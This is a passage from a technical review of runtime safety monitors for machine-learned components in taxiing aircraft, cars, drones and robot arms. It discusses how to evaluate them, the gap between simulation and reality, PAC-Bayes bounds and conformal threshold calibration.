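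The time split also affects the violation rate in the driving test data. The team cut the laps wherever the car had left the track, so many episodes end with the car running off the road, and the last fifth of an episode is the part most likely to contain a violation. This makes more violations available for testing, but it also raises the base rate above that of ordinary driving.

The study's confidence intervals come from training each network 30 times and testing it on the same windows, so they show how much the random choices in training affect the score. They don't measure how much the score depends on which runs are in the test set. To estimate that, a developer can draw whole runs at random from the test set, with replacement, and recompute the score many times.

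### Violations that began long before the warning

The published figures suggest that most violation windows in the distance test come from aircraft that were already past the limit, such as those following an imaginary line beside the real one.

About 1,040 runs had a distance violation in their test part, and those parts contained about 49,000 violation windows, or 47 per run. But the test part of a 200-second run has only about 40 windows. The averages are rounded, and the team may have counted windows slightly differently, but the numbers fit only if the aircraft was past the limit for nearly the whole test part in most of these runs.

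A monitor could do well on such data just by warning whenever the last measured distance is 5 m or more, since that rule misses only the three windows before each new crossing. If the aircraft never came back inside the limit, the rule would match TFT's F₃ score of 0.992 with up to about 145 new crossings in the test data. The study compared four neural networks but did not test such a rule, so its distance scores do not show how much the networks improve on a plain distance check.

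The heading results are better evidence that TFT can predict a violation before it starts. About 440 runs had a heading violation in their test part, with an average of five violation windows each. With a three-second horizon, a violation that lasts three seconds produces five violation windows, three of which are early, meaning they come before the violation starts. If each run had one such violation, there were about 1,300 early windows. TFT missed 154 heading violation windows, so even if all of them were early, it would have caught about 88% of the early windows.

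Forecasting that a violation will continue can also be useful, for example if the fallback has failed and a person needs to know that the aircraft is still outside the limit. That is a reason to score those windows separately instead of dropping them. For early warning, developers should report how many seconds before the crossing the first warning came.

### Testing the monitor in the loop

Sharifi and colleagues tested their monitors on recorded runs, in which a warning had no effect on the aircraft. In operation, a warning triggers the fallback, which changes the rest of the run, so a recorded run is a fair test only up to the first warning. A working monitor would have prevented most of the 49,000 violation windows by stopping the aircraft before it settled on the wrong line.

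A correct warning can also come too late to help. Suppose an aircraft rolls at 5 m/s with a heading 10° off the centreline, so it moves sideways at 0.87 m/s. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs 8.3 m to stop and moves 1.4 m sideways while braking.

| Warning before the crossing | Distance left to the limit | Where the aircraft stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.6 m | 1.2 m inside the limit |
| 2 s | 1.7 m | 0.3 m inside the limit |
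| 1 s | 0.9 m | 0.6 m outside the limit |

A test on recorded windows counts all three warnings as correct, but the last one does not prevent the violation.

Fallbacks can themselves be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues point out that an emergency stop may be unsafe for a car on a motorway, and that handing control to a driver can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction. Fallbacks also create situations that the training histories may lack. For example, a data set of uninterrupted runs contains no aircraft that stops 4.7 m from the line and starts again from there.

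Developers can find these problems by running each scenario in the simulator with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues describe driving experiments by Stocco and colleagues that do this, counting the failures the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions. They also describe a taxiing study by Cofer and colleagues, whose monitoring system prevented every runway exit in the team's simulated test cases.

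Tests on recorded runs are still worth doing. They are quick, since TFT needs about two milliseconds per forecast, and they let developers rule out poor monitors before running more simulations. In these tests, developers should score only the first warning in each run, which also stops one long violation from counting dozens of times.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for comparing a system with and without its monitor. Each situation gets a safety score and a mission score, which add up how safe the system is and how well it does its job from that moment on. The measures are differences between average scores:

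- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score with a perfect learned component minus the score with the real component and the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

In an invented example, an aircraft taxis in 1,000 simulated scenarios. A run gets a safety score of 1 if the aircraft stays within 5 m of the line and 0 otherwise. It gets a mission score of 1 if the aircraft reaches its destination without being stopped. Without a monitor, the aircraft breaks the 5 m limit in 20 runs but reaches its destination in all 1,000.

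| What happens with the monitor | Runs |
|---|---|
| Would have broken the limit, stops in time | 15 |
| Would have broken the limit, stops too late | 3 |
| Would have broken the limit, no warning | 2 |
| Would have been safe, stops unnecessarily | 49 |
| Would have been safe, skids past the limit while stopping | 1 |
| Safe, no warning | 930 |

With the monitor, 15 + 49 + 930 = 994 runs stay within the limit, compared with 980 without it. The safety gain is therefore 14 runs in 1,000, or 1.4%, and the residual hazard is 0.6%. Together they equal the 2% hazard of the system without a monitor. The monitor stops 68 runs, so the availability cost is 6.8%, or 5% if we count only the stops in runs that would have been safe.

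The monitor warned in 18 of the 20 dangerous runs, a recall of 90%, but it removed only 70% of the hazard. Recall measures only whether the monitor warned, not what happened after the warning.

Developers can also use finer safety scores, for example by giving a run that reaches 5.2 m a much better score than one in which the aircraft leaves the runway. The drawback is that a monitor's results then depend on how the developer values different outcomes. Guerin and colleagues want developers to state those choices openly so that others can check them against the system's safety requirements.

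Developers don't need to simulate every run in full both with and without the monitor, because the two versions are the same until the first warning. They can feed the recorded histories to the monitor, find the runs in which it warns, and simulate only those again from the moment of the warning. In the example, that means 68 partial runs instead of 1,000 full ones. This works only if the simulator can restart from a saved state and reproduce its results. If the results aren't reproducible, some of the differences between the two versions come from chance.

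For a component that processes single images, the measures can be computed by counting images. Dario and colleagues define safety gain as the share of images that the monitor rightly rejects, residual hazard as the share with wrong detections that it accepts, and availability cost as the share with correct detections that it rejects. In their runway test, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Three monitors together caught about half of these errors, a safety gain of 9.7%, but also rejected correct detections on 31.1% of the images.

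Hazards are rarer in data from ordinary driving. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested monitors on photographs from real roads. The monitors used conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to predict when an object detector would miss something. The researchers counted an error as hazardous if the detector missed a stopped car ahead, which happened in about 0.5% of the images.

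| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple probability model | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network removed most of the hazard, but only by rejecting correct results on more than three-quarters of the images. Salvi and colleagues prefer their own fuzzy-rule monitor because it rarely interferes, but its safety gain of zero means it caught none of the hazardous errors.

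Only about a dozen of the roughly 2,300 test images contained a hazardous error, too few to rank the monitors reliably. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in every row, because every row uses the same detector, but the sums range from 0.38% to 0.57%. The monitors were also trained to predict any missed object, and most missed objects were harmless, which partly explains why the monitors interfered so often.

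## Differences between the simulator and real operation

All the scores in the taxiing study come from the simulator that produced the training data, so they can't show how the reality gap would affect the monitor on a real runway. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a review of 235 studies of this gap, describes two ways it misleads testers. Some real failures never appear in a simulator that is easier than the real world, which creates false confidence. A simulator that is harder than the real world creates false alarms, because some of its failures don't recur in reality.

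A simulator can differ more from real operation when it is used to train a monitor than when it is used for testing. A tester wants to know whether a particular scenario would end in a crash in real operation. A monitor takes the real system's last few seconds as input and forecasts the next few, so only the link between a stretch of history and what follows it has to carry over from the simulator. For example, the simulated aircraft may start to drift at second 90 and the real one at second 40, but the forecast can still be right if that kind of drift continues in the same way in both.

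### Four parts of the gap

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, localisation, the vehicle's movement, and the computer that runs the driving software. For training a monitor, four groups are enough, because each damages the data differently.

| Part of the gap | Example for the taxiing aircraft | Damage to the training data |
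|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Real centreline paint is worn, rendered paint is clean | The network's estimates contain the wrong kind of errors |
| Physics and timing | The real nose wheel pulls slightly to one side | The same history leads to a different path, so labels are wrong |
| Behaviour of others | A tug driver brakes later than the simulated one | Labels of near misses and collisions are wrong |
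| Conditions nobody modelled | Standing water reflects the sky | No history contains the condition |

Differences between simulated and real sensors change the monitor's inputs but mostly not its labels, because the simulator computes the labels from the true position. If glare makes the network's estimates jump by 2 m between consecutive real images, but rendered images produce only steady errors, the monitor's training data has no examples of jumpy estimates before a violation.

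Differences in physics can produce wrong labels even when the inputs look familiar. Suppose the real aircraft's nose wheel always points 2° farther right than the controller commands. By the steering rule given earlier, the aircraft then rolls straight when 0.74p = 2, which is 2.7 m right of the line, even with perfect estimates. If the network also places the aircraft 3 m too far left, the aircraft settles 5.7 m right of the line, beyond the 5 m limit. In a simulator with a correctly aligned wheel, the same network error leaves the aircraft 3 m right of the line, so those simulated windows are labeled safe.

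The behaviour of other vehicles matters little on an empty runway but a great deal in traffic. If simulated drivers always brake in time, dangerous cut-ins are labelled safe, and if they never react, ordinary merges end in crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

A simulator may leave out a condition as ordinary as battery charge. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a small self-driving car with its simulated copy. They had to recharge the real car whenever its battery fell below 11.8 volts, because a weaker battery impaired its driving. A developer who had only the simulator would have no reason to record battery voltage.

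Few studies measure enough to separate these parts of the gap. Only 61 of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues report measurements from more than one of four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. When a study measures just one family, readers cannot tell whether the difference it found is the one that changed the outcome.

### From the simulator to a test track

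In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated scenarios on a track with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Apollo. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian, represented on the track by a dummy pulled by a motor, stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

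For the simulations, the team built a digital twin, a virtual copy of the site. They drove around collecting laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs, and turned these into a 3D model that included the bumps and cracks in the road.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team chose seven cases and drove 23 runs on the track:

| What happened in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
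|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar cases were unsafe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the top row was a collision with the dummy. The simulator was therefore useful for finding dangerous cases, although 23 runs of a single scenario are too few to give reliable rates.

The simulator predicted distances much less accurately. In one of the borderline cases, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian. The real car came within 1.94 m on its first run, then stayed 6.36 m and 5.73 m away on the other two. In another case, the distance was 4.78 m in simulation and between 3.4 m and 14.4 m on the track. In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed farther away than the simulated one, so the simulator was usually too pessimistic, with a few dangerous exceptions.

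Part of this scatter comes from the track equipment. The platform under the dummy could not start automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Since the dummy was meant to move at 1 m/s, starting it a second late would put it a metre behind its planned position.

To remove such errors from the comparison, the team took four track runs with accurate GPS records, worked out what the dummy had actually done, and simulated each run five times with those values. They then measured the average difference between paths, on a scale where 1 means two paths are a metre apart throughout. The real path differed from the simulated ones by 0.9 to 1.4, while the five simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4. Apollo's non-determinism therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the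 simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

These figures compare whole runs. A monitor starts each forecast from the latest measured distance, so only the difference that builds up within its forecast horizon affects it. A monitor that relied on the scenario parameters alone would be affected by all of it.

Replaying the records also gave the team a likely cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner switched back and forth between yielding and going first. The planner runs the same code on the track and in the simulator, so a monitor that reads its decisions has a fair chance of detecting this switching in both.

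### A small car and its digital twin

Track tests are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day just to set up the scenario. Stocco and colleagues could make many more comparisons because they used a Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model, on an 11 m indoor track. They put a photograph of the track into the simulator and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real one.

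The study used three neural networks that steer from camera images. Each was trained twice, once on real images for the real car and once on rendered images for the digital twin.

The two cars' networks therefore had the same design but different weights, so this comparison is less direct than the one on the track.

The real car could not measure its own position, so another network estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm, or 4% of the track's width. Over 50 normal laps, the distributions of steering angles for the real car and the twin were statistically indistinguishable. The distributions of their positions on the track differed significantly, although the difference was negligible in size for one of the three driving networks. The real car also drove less smoothly and corrected its steering more often, which an open-loop check of the steering angles would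 have missed.

The team also measured each network's uncertainty by repeating its predictions with random parts of the network switched off and computing how much the predictions varied. They varied more on the real car than in the simulator.

Next, they disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, at five strengths each. With three networks, this made 285 set-ups, and each car drove one lap per set-up.

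| Result | Set-ups |
|---|---|
| Equally severe failure, or none, in both | 165 |
| Worse on the real car | 76 |
| Worse in simulation | 44 |

The real car left the track in 25 (29%) of the 86 set-ups in which the simulated car completed its lap without a failure. With only one lap per set-up, chance explains some of these mismatches, but the real car's failures were also more severe on average than the simulated car's for all three networks.

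The mix of failures also differed. Simulated weather, such as fog and snow, most consistently drove the twin off the track for good, while blur was the main cause for the real car. Training histories from the twin would therefore contain too few failures caused by blur. They would also contain too many caused by images designed to fool the network. These images did more harm in simulation in 16 of 36 set-ups and more harm on the real car in none, probably because noise in real images weakens such attacks.

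Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated which part of the gap matters most for a small car like this. They drove matching indoor courses in four ways:

| Method | Camera and depth images | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual objects added | Real |
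| Real test | Real | Real |

Differences in perception changed the cars' behaviour more than differences in movement did, and mixed reality came closest to the real tests. But the tests used a small car on a flat indoor floor, where the physics is fairly easy to simulate. Mixed reality is also attractive for collecting training histories because the car can hit a virtual obstacle without damage while its camera records a real room.

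### Forces that no tyre can produce

The accuracy of a simulator's physics matters more when a vehicle moves violently. Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, studied the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180° and drives off forwards. They simulated 1,152 J-turns in CARLA and performed two with a real Mini Cooper in an empty car park.

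| Quantity | Successful simulated turns, average | Real turn 1 | Real turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 181.6° | 179.3° | 170.7° |
| Peak turning rate | 150° per second | 40° per second | 128° per second |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 17.0 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 0.25° | 2.6° | 1.9° |

The simulated sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value. Much of the difference may be due to speed, since the real car peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated one at 12.8 m/s. On the same curve, acceleration grows with the square of the speed, so the higher speed alone could explain a factor of about five.

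The difference in roll is stronger evidence of a fault in the simulator. The simulated car cornered harder than the real one, so it should have leaned more, but it leaned only about a tenth as much. Some simulated runs also reached about 4.9 g of lateral acceleration, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

In the simulator, peak acceleration averaged 21.4 m/s² in failed turns and 17.0 m/s² in successful ones, so a monitor trained on these data might learn a threshold around 19 m/s². Tyres on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can deliver only about 8.8 m/s², so the monitor would never warn in a real car.

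The same experiments show how a simulator's quirks can end up in the labels. CARLA sometimes reported a collision while resetting the scene between runs. For this reason alone, 73 turns failed the team's built-in score, although they passed the stricter test the team had designed. No turn succeeded if it began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A real car is never dropped into a scene, so developers should cut those first moments from the histories.

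### Two simulators instead of one

A digital twin can take up to five years to build, so many companies use general-purpose simulators that don't represent any particular vehicle. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) asked whether two such simulators, which they call digital siblings, can make up for each other's faults. They chose BeamNG, which models a car as flexible parts, and Udacity, which treats it as rigid.

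The team generated roads in each simulator and ran every road in both. They grouped similar roads, for example those with three curves and the same maximum curvature, computed the share of failures in each group for each simulator, and multiplied the two shares. If the car always fails on a group of roads in Udacity but never in BeamNG, the result is 1 × 0 = 0, so the method reports a failure only when both simulators produce one.

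The predictions were checked by running the same roads in the Donkey Car's digital twin. For the steering network DAVE-2, the correlation with the twin's failures was 0.65 for BeamNG alone, 0.58 for Udacity alone and 0.71 for the two combined. Across three networks, each tested with plain rendered images and with images altered to look real, the combination had the highest correlation in four of six cases. In one of the other two, it had a lower correlation than either simulator alone.

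The twin is also a simulator. In 29% of the set-ups that Stocco and colleagues compared, the real car failed after the simulated car completed the lap. Agreement with the twin is therefore only indirect evidence about the real car.

Multiplying the shares also suits testing better than training a monitor. It removes failures that occur in only one simulator, which saves testers from chasing false alarms but may also discard real failures. A developer training a monitor can instead keep the histories from both simulators, so that a pattern peculiar to one is less likely to dominate. Biagiola and colleagues did not train a monitor, so this benefit is untested.

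### A drone monitor that worked outside the simulator

Farid and colleagues, whose small example showed why a monitor learns not to raise alarms when failures are rare, also tested their monitors on real machines, including a Parrot Swing drone that had to avoid obstacles. A neural network used a depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance, to choose the drone's next manoeuvre from a fixed set.

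In one setting, the obstacles stood in random places. In the other, the team hid extra obstacles behind the visible ones, and the drone had to choose its path from its starting position. Without a monitor, the drone crashed in 25.3% of simulated runs in the first setting and 51.4% in the second.

The monitor was a second neural network. It received 20 depth images per second and used the latest four to predict whether the drone would crash. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so a useful warning had to come at least ten images before the crash. After a warning, the drone stopped and landed.

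| | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Proven limit on the error | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Error in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Error in 15 real flights | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The error rate is the share of runs with a missed crash or a false alarm. After each warning in a real flight, the team repeated the flight without the monitor to find out whether the drone would have crashed. The monitor's only errors were three unnecessary stops, one with random obstacles and two with hidden ones. It warned in all 11 flights that would have ended in a crash.

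Fifteen flights per setting are enough to show that the monitor's performance did not drop drastically outside the simulator, but too few to measure its error rate precisely. One error in 15 flights is compatible with a true error rate from 0.2% to 32%. A monitor that missed one crash in five on average would still catch all 11 crashes about 9% of the time.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

The proven limits in the table come from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error on new cases from the same source as the training cases. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In this method, developers train a probability distribution over networks and draw a network from it when they need a monitor. It works in three steps:

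1. Train a starting distribution, the prior, on 10,000 simulated environments.
2. Adjust it on another 10,000 environments to get the final distribution, the posterior.
3. Compute the limit from the posterior's error on the second set and its distance from the prior.

The limit is

error on new environments ≤ error on the second set + √((KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N)

Here N is the number of environments in the second set, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of that set.

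The KL term penalises memorisation by loosening the bound when the distribution has to move far from the prior to fit the second set, since it may then have learned chance features of that data. Farid and colleagues split the data because the prior must not depend on the second set.

With N = 10,000 environments and δ = 1%, the square-root term adds 2.2 percentage points even if the posterior equals the prior, and 3.2 points if the KL divergence between them is 10. With only 100 environments, it would add 19.5 points even if the two were equal. In the drone experiment, the limits were tight, at 2.7 and 2.9 points above the errors in simulation.

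Each environment counts as one data point, however many images the drone recorded in it, because the error is defined over the whole run. This avoids treating overlapping windows, which are far from independent, as separate data points.

The bound holds for any distribution of environments, as long as new environments come from the same distribution. Here that distribution is the simulator's, so the bound covers a laboratory flight only to the extent that the laboratory behaves like another environment drawn from the simulator.

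### Why the gap was small

Farid and colleagues arranged the experiment so that this was nearly true.

- **Physics:** They first flew the manoeuvres with the real drone, recorded its path with a motion-capture system and used these recorded paths in the simulator. The simulated motion therefore included the real drone's irregularities.
- **Sensors:** In the laboratory, motion capture located the drone and the obstacles, and a program computed the depth image from their positions. The monitor never received an image from a real depth camera.

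There was also nothing around the drone except the obstacles, so the behaviour of other traffic played no part. The remaining problems were mainly differences between a new flight and the recorded ones, and errors in the measured positions. The experiment is good evidence that a monitor can transfer when developers control the gap between simulation and real operation, but weak evidence about a drone that has to use its own camera outdoors.

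In the team's other experiment, which kept a real camera, a robot arm had to pick up a mug without hitting it hard. Its monitor used colour and depth images from the arm's wrist. During training, the team added noise to the simulated images and gave the mugs random colours. They trained monitors for three versions of the arm's control network, which had different failure rates, and tested each in 30 real attempts with 18 different mugs.

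| Failure rate of the arm | Proven limit | Error in simulation | Error in real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.7% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 13.0% | 10.1% | 13.3% |
| High | 14.2% | 11.8% | 13.3% |

The error was higher in real operation than in simulation every time, and in one case it slightly exceeded the proven limit. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the team also names differences between simulated and real camera images as a possible cause. Two of the monitors missed a failure. Still, the results stayed close to the simulation, which suggests that training on simulated images can carry over to real operation when the scene is simple and the developers vary its appearance in training.

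### Which inputs carry over best

Measurements of where things are relative to each other are the strongest candidates for signals that match between simulation and real operation. In the J-turns, the change of heading matched the simulation even though the simulated forces were far off. The drone's depth images were purely geometric and computed from positions.

In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a failure forecaster on the same principle. Their robot arm repeatedly fits a wrench onto a nut and turns it. They trained the forecaster on 10,000 simulated attempts, using the recent positions and angles of the wrench relative to the nut as input. A camera-based tracker supplies these measurements on the real robot, so the forecaster needs no raw images. To imitate the tracker's errors, the team added errors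 of up to 2 mm and 10° to the simulated measurements. When the forecast chance of success falls too low, the robot lifts the wrench and tries again.

Liu and colleagues chose not to provide a PAC-Bayes or conformal guarantee because real friction and deformation differ from the simulation, which breaks the assumption that simulated and real data share one distribution.

The small-car study does not necessarily contradict this preference for geometry, even though the steering angles matched between simulation and reality and the positions did not. A monitor can cope with a car that takes a different path, as long as the monitor's training covered such positions and 10 cm left of the centre means the same thing in both settings. The matching steering angles hid that the cars drove differently. A good input must be measured in a similar way in simulation and reality and have a stable relationship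 to what happens next, and similar distributions guarantee neither.

Rates of movement are the next best choice. At a given curvature, a car's turning rate grows with its speed, so Shekar and colleagues recommend dividing the turning rate by speed before comparing the simulator with the real car. Forces and roll depend on details of the tyres and suspension, so a developer should leave them out unless real measurements confirm the simulated values.

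The network's uncertainty was higher on the real car than in simulation, so a warning threshold set in simulation would be too low and cause false alarms. But uncertainty in simulation still helped identify the set-ups in which only the real car failed, as 21 of those 25 were in the half with the highest uncertainty. Developers might therefore keep uncertainty as an input but set its threshold on real runs.

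The 31 inputs to the taxiing monitor by Sharifi and colleagues can be ranked by how well they should transfer to a real aircraft. Nine are past values of the safety metric, which is geometric and should transfer best if the position measurement is good. Eighteen are TinyTaxiNet's estimates, which have the same meaning on a real aircraft but contain errors that depend on how X-Plane draws the runway. The last four are scenario parameters. Starting distance and heading are also geometric, but cloud cover and time of day help the forecast only through their effect on rendered images. If real clouds affect TinyTaxiNet differently, the monitor will apply a rule that holds only in X-Plane.

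A monitor that relies on geometry alone warns later, because a vehicle's position changes only after something has gone wrong. With a dirty lens, the network's estimates may become erratic several seconds before the aircraft leaves its line, and a monitor without those estimates cannot use this early sign. How much the delay matters depends on the fallback. Stopping may still work for an aircraft at taxiing speed but may come too late for a car on a motorway.

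## Combining simulated histories with a little real data

A developer with thousands of simulated runs can often collect a few dozen real ones. These are rarely enough to train a monitor, but they can show where the simulator wrongly predicts safety. The developer can also use them to set the monitor's warning threshold, or to measure the gap between simulation and reality and widen a threshold set in simulation to allow for it.

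### Real trials where the simulator predicts safety

To find failures that the simulator misses, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, choose real trials only from scenarios that look safe so far. Their predictor uses the scenario parameters to estimate a risk score for a whole run. The method has three steps:

1. Simulate 900 evenly spaced scenarios, without noise and then with several levels of noise. Mark a scenario as risky if it fails without noise or at every noise level.
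2. Choose some of the real trials from the remaining scenarios. Spread them out, and favour scenarios in which the simulated system passes through a wide range of states. Fit a Gaussian process to the simulated risky scenarios and the real results together.
3. Run the remaining trials one at a time. For each, pick a scenario that the current model predicts to be safe and that is far from all earlier trials, run it on the real system, and refit the model.

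They tried this on a robot arm and a small racing car, and tested each predictor on 20 further real trials with random scenarios.

| | Robot arm | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Push a T-shaped block to a target | Follow a winding path |
| Scenario parameters | Block's starting position | Width of the path, speed |
| Real trials used to build the predictor | 20 | 30 |
| Failures predicted, simulation only | 11% | 36% |
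| Failures predicted, with real trials | 89% | 100% |
| Safe runs predicted, simulation only | 91% | 100% |
| Safe runs predicted, with real trials | 82% | 100% |

The percentages reported for the arm imply that 9 of its 20 test trials failed. The simulation-only predictor caught one of these failures. The improved predictor caught eight but raised one more false alarm. Catching eight of nine is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 52% to almost 100%, so the improvement is clear but its size is uncertain.

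In both cases the simulator left out one physical limit. The real arm could not reach everywhere, and the real car slipped at high speed. Each omission affected a large, connected part of a space with only two parameters, so 20 or 30 trials were enough to find it. That many trials would almost certainly miss a failure confined to 0.1% of the scenarios, like the one in the earlier taxiing example.

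The method also corrects the simulator only where it underestimates risk. It never runs a real trial of a scenario that failed in simulation, so the model keeps the simulated risk there. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, the real car usually stayed farther from the pedestrian than the simulated car did. A simulator that is too pessimistic in this way would leave the predictor with false alarms that the method's real trials could not remove.

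This predictor makes its forecast before the run starts and uses no history, so it is not a runtime monitor. A developer could apply the same idea to a monitor by choosing real runs in conditions where the monitor raises no alarm in simulation, then adding any unexpected failures to its training data. Parashar and colleagues did not test this. It would mean looking for failures on real hardware, which is harmless with a plastic block but would require a safety pilot and a wide runway with an aircraft.

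### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Real runs can also correct the threshold of a monitor whose forecasts stay as they are. The usual tool is conformal prediction. Lindemann and colleagues describe the general procedure, which would work like this for the taxiing aircraft:

1. Collect K runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Give each run a score that is large when the monitor did badly. Here, the score is the largest amount by which the forecast safety metric fell short of the true one at any moment.
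3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate δ and compute p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The p-th smallest score is the margin C.
5. In operation, add C to every forecast and warn if the sum is zero or more.

With 19 runs and an error rate of 5%, p is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so C is the largest of the 19 scores. If C is 0.6 m, the monitor warns whenever it forecasts a distance of 4.4 m or more. With 18 runs, p would still round up to 19, but there would be only 18 scores, so no finite margin would give the guarantee.

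If the next run comes from the same distribution as the 19 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a one in 20 chance of being the largest. This guarantee holds however bad the forecaster is, but a bad forecaster leads to a large margin and many false alarms.

Each run contributes only one score, because its overlapping time windows are not independent.

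The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that a developer might collect. For about one set in ten, the chosen margin would have a true error rate above 11%. Collecting more runs makes such a high error rate less likely.

A more serious limitation is that the 5% is a share of all runs, not of dangerous ones. If one taxi run in 100 breaks the limit, a monitor could miss every violation and still meet the 5% guarantee, which is another form of the base-rate problem. To bound the share of violations that the monitor misses, the developer has to compute the margin from runs with violations. A 5% error rate then requires at least 19 such runs, which are hard to get on a real runway.

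Robot developers often calibrate on successful runs instead, which bounds false alarms. Park and colleagues compute a separate threshold for each moment of a run from the average and spread of the failure scores in successful runs. They take those runs from familiar tasks and apply the thresholds to new ones, and they acknowledge that the assumption of a common distribution then holds only approximately. Successful runs had similar scores on familiar and new tasks, which is some evidence that the thresholds carry over.

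Real trials chosen by the method of Parashar and colleagues should not be reused for conformal prediction, which requires that a new run be equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration runs. The method deliberately picks unusual trials, so a run from normal operation would not meet that requirement.

### A threshold from real runs for a monitor trained in simulation

With their robot monitor SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues tested training in simulation and setting the threshold on a real robot. The monitor computes failure scores from the internal activity of the model that controls the robot, then uses conformal prediction to turn the scores into alarms, with a threshold that changes during the run.

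The team recorded runs in ordinary scenes and in slightly altered ones where the task stayed the same. For example, they put a plush toy or a marker next to the target, changed the background, or reworded "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". These alterations are meant to resemble the changes a robot will meet in use.

For the robot model π0, the team had the following runs:

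| Purpose | Where | Runs | Of these, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Simulator | 539 | 31 |
| Training | Real robot | 76 | 53 |
| Setting the threshold | Real robot, ordinary scenes | 42 | 28 |
| Setting the threshold | Real robot, altered scenes | 30 | 21 |

One version of the monitor trained only in the simulator and used real runs in altered scenes to set its threshold. The other used real runs for both training and setting the threshold. Both were tested on detecting failures on the real robot. The scores below are averages over many threshold settings. F1 is like F₃ but weights precision and recall equally. The area under the curve measures how well the failure scores separate failed runs from successful ones.

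| | F1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training and threshold from real runs | 0.478 | 0.228 |
| Training in simulation, threshold from real runs | 0.523 | 0.410 |

Random guessing normally gives an area of 0.5, but here the area covers only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reach, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean the monitor is worse than chance.

The monitor trained in simulation did better on both measures and needed no real training runs. But its F1 score is still poor. In the paper's main comparison on the real robot with π0, a monitor that always predicts failure scored 0.732. SAFECAST with real training runs averaged 0.541 there, over a slightly different set of thresholds, and did not exceed 0.665 at any setting.

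Always predicting failure does so well because about 58% of the test runs failed, as its F1 score implies. Such a monitor would be useless in operation, and SAFECAST may have learned something despite losing to it, but SAFECAST's F1 score gives no reason to install it on this robot. With another robot model, π0-FAST, SAFECAST beat the constant alarm, with an F1 of 0.805 against 0.765.

The experiment does not show why simulation helped. The simulated training set had seven times as many runs as the real one but fewer failures, so it cannot have helped by supplying more failures. The experiment also did not include a real-robot test of a monitor whose training data and threshold both came from simulation, so it is unclear how much the threshold set on real data contributed.

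The number of calibration runs matters too. SAFECAST computes its threshold from successful runs, and only nine of the 30 runs in altered scenes succeeded. With those nine alone, the lowest error rate the rank formula allows would be 10%. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that altered scenes bring the calibration runs closer to real use but do not restore the formal guarantee. Adding many more kinds of alteration generally made detection worse, so the choice of conditions in the calibration runs seems to matter more than the number of conditions.

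### Widening the threshold by the size of the gap

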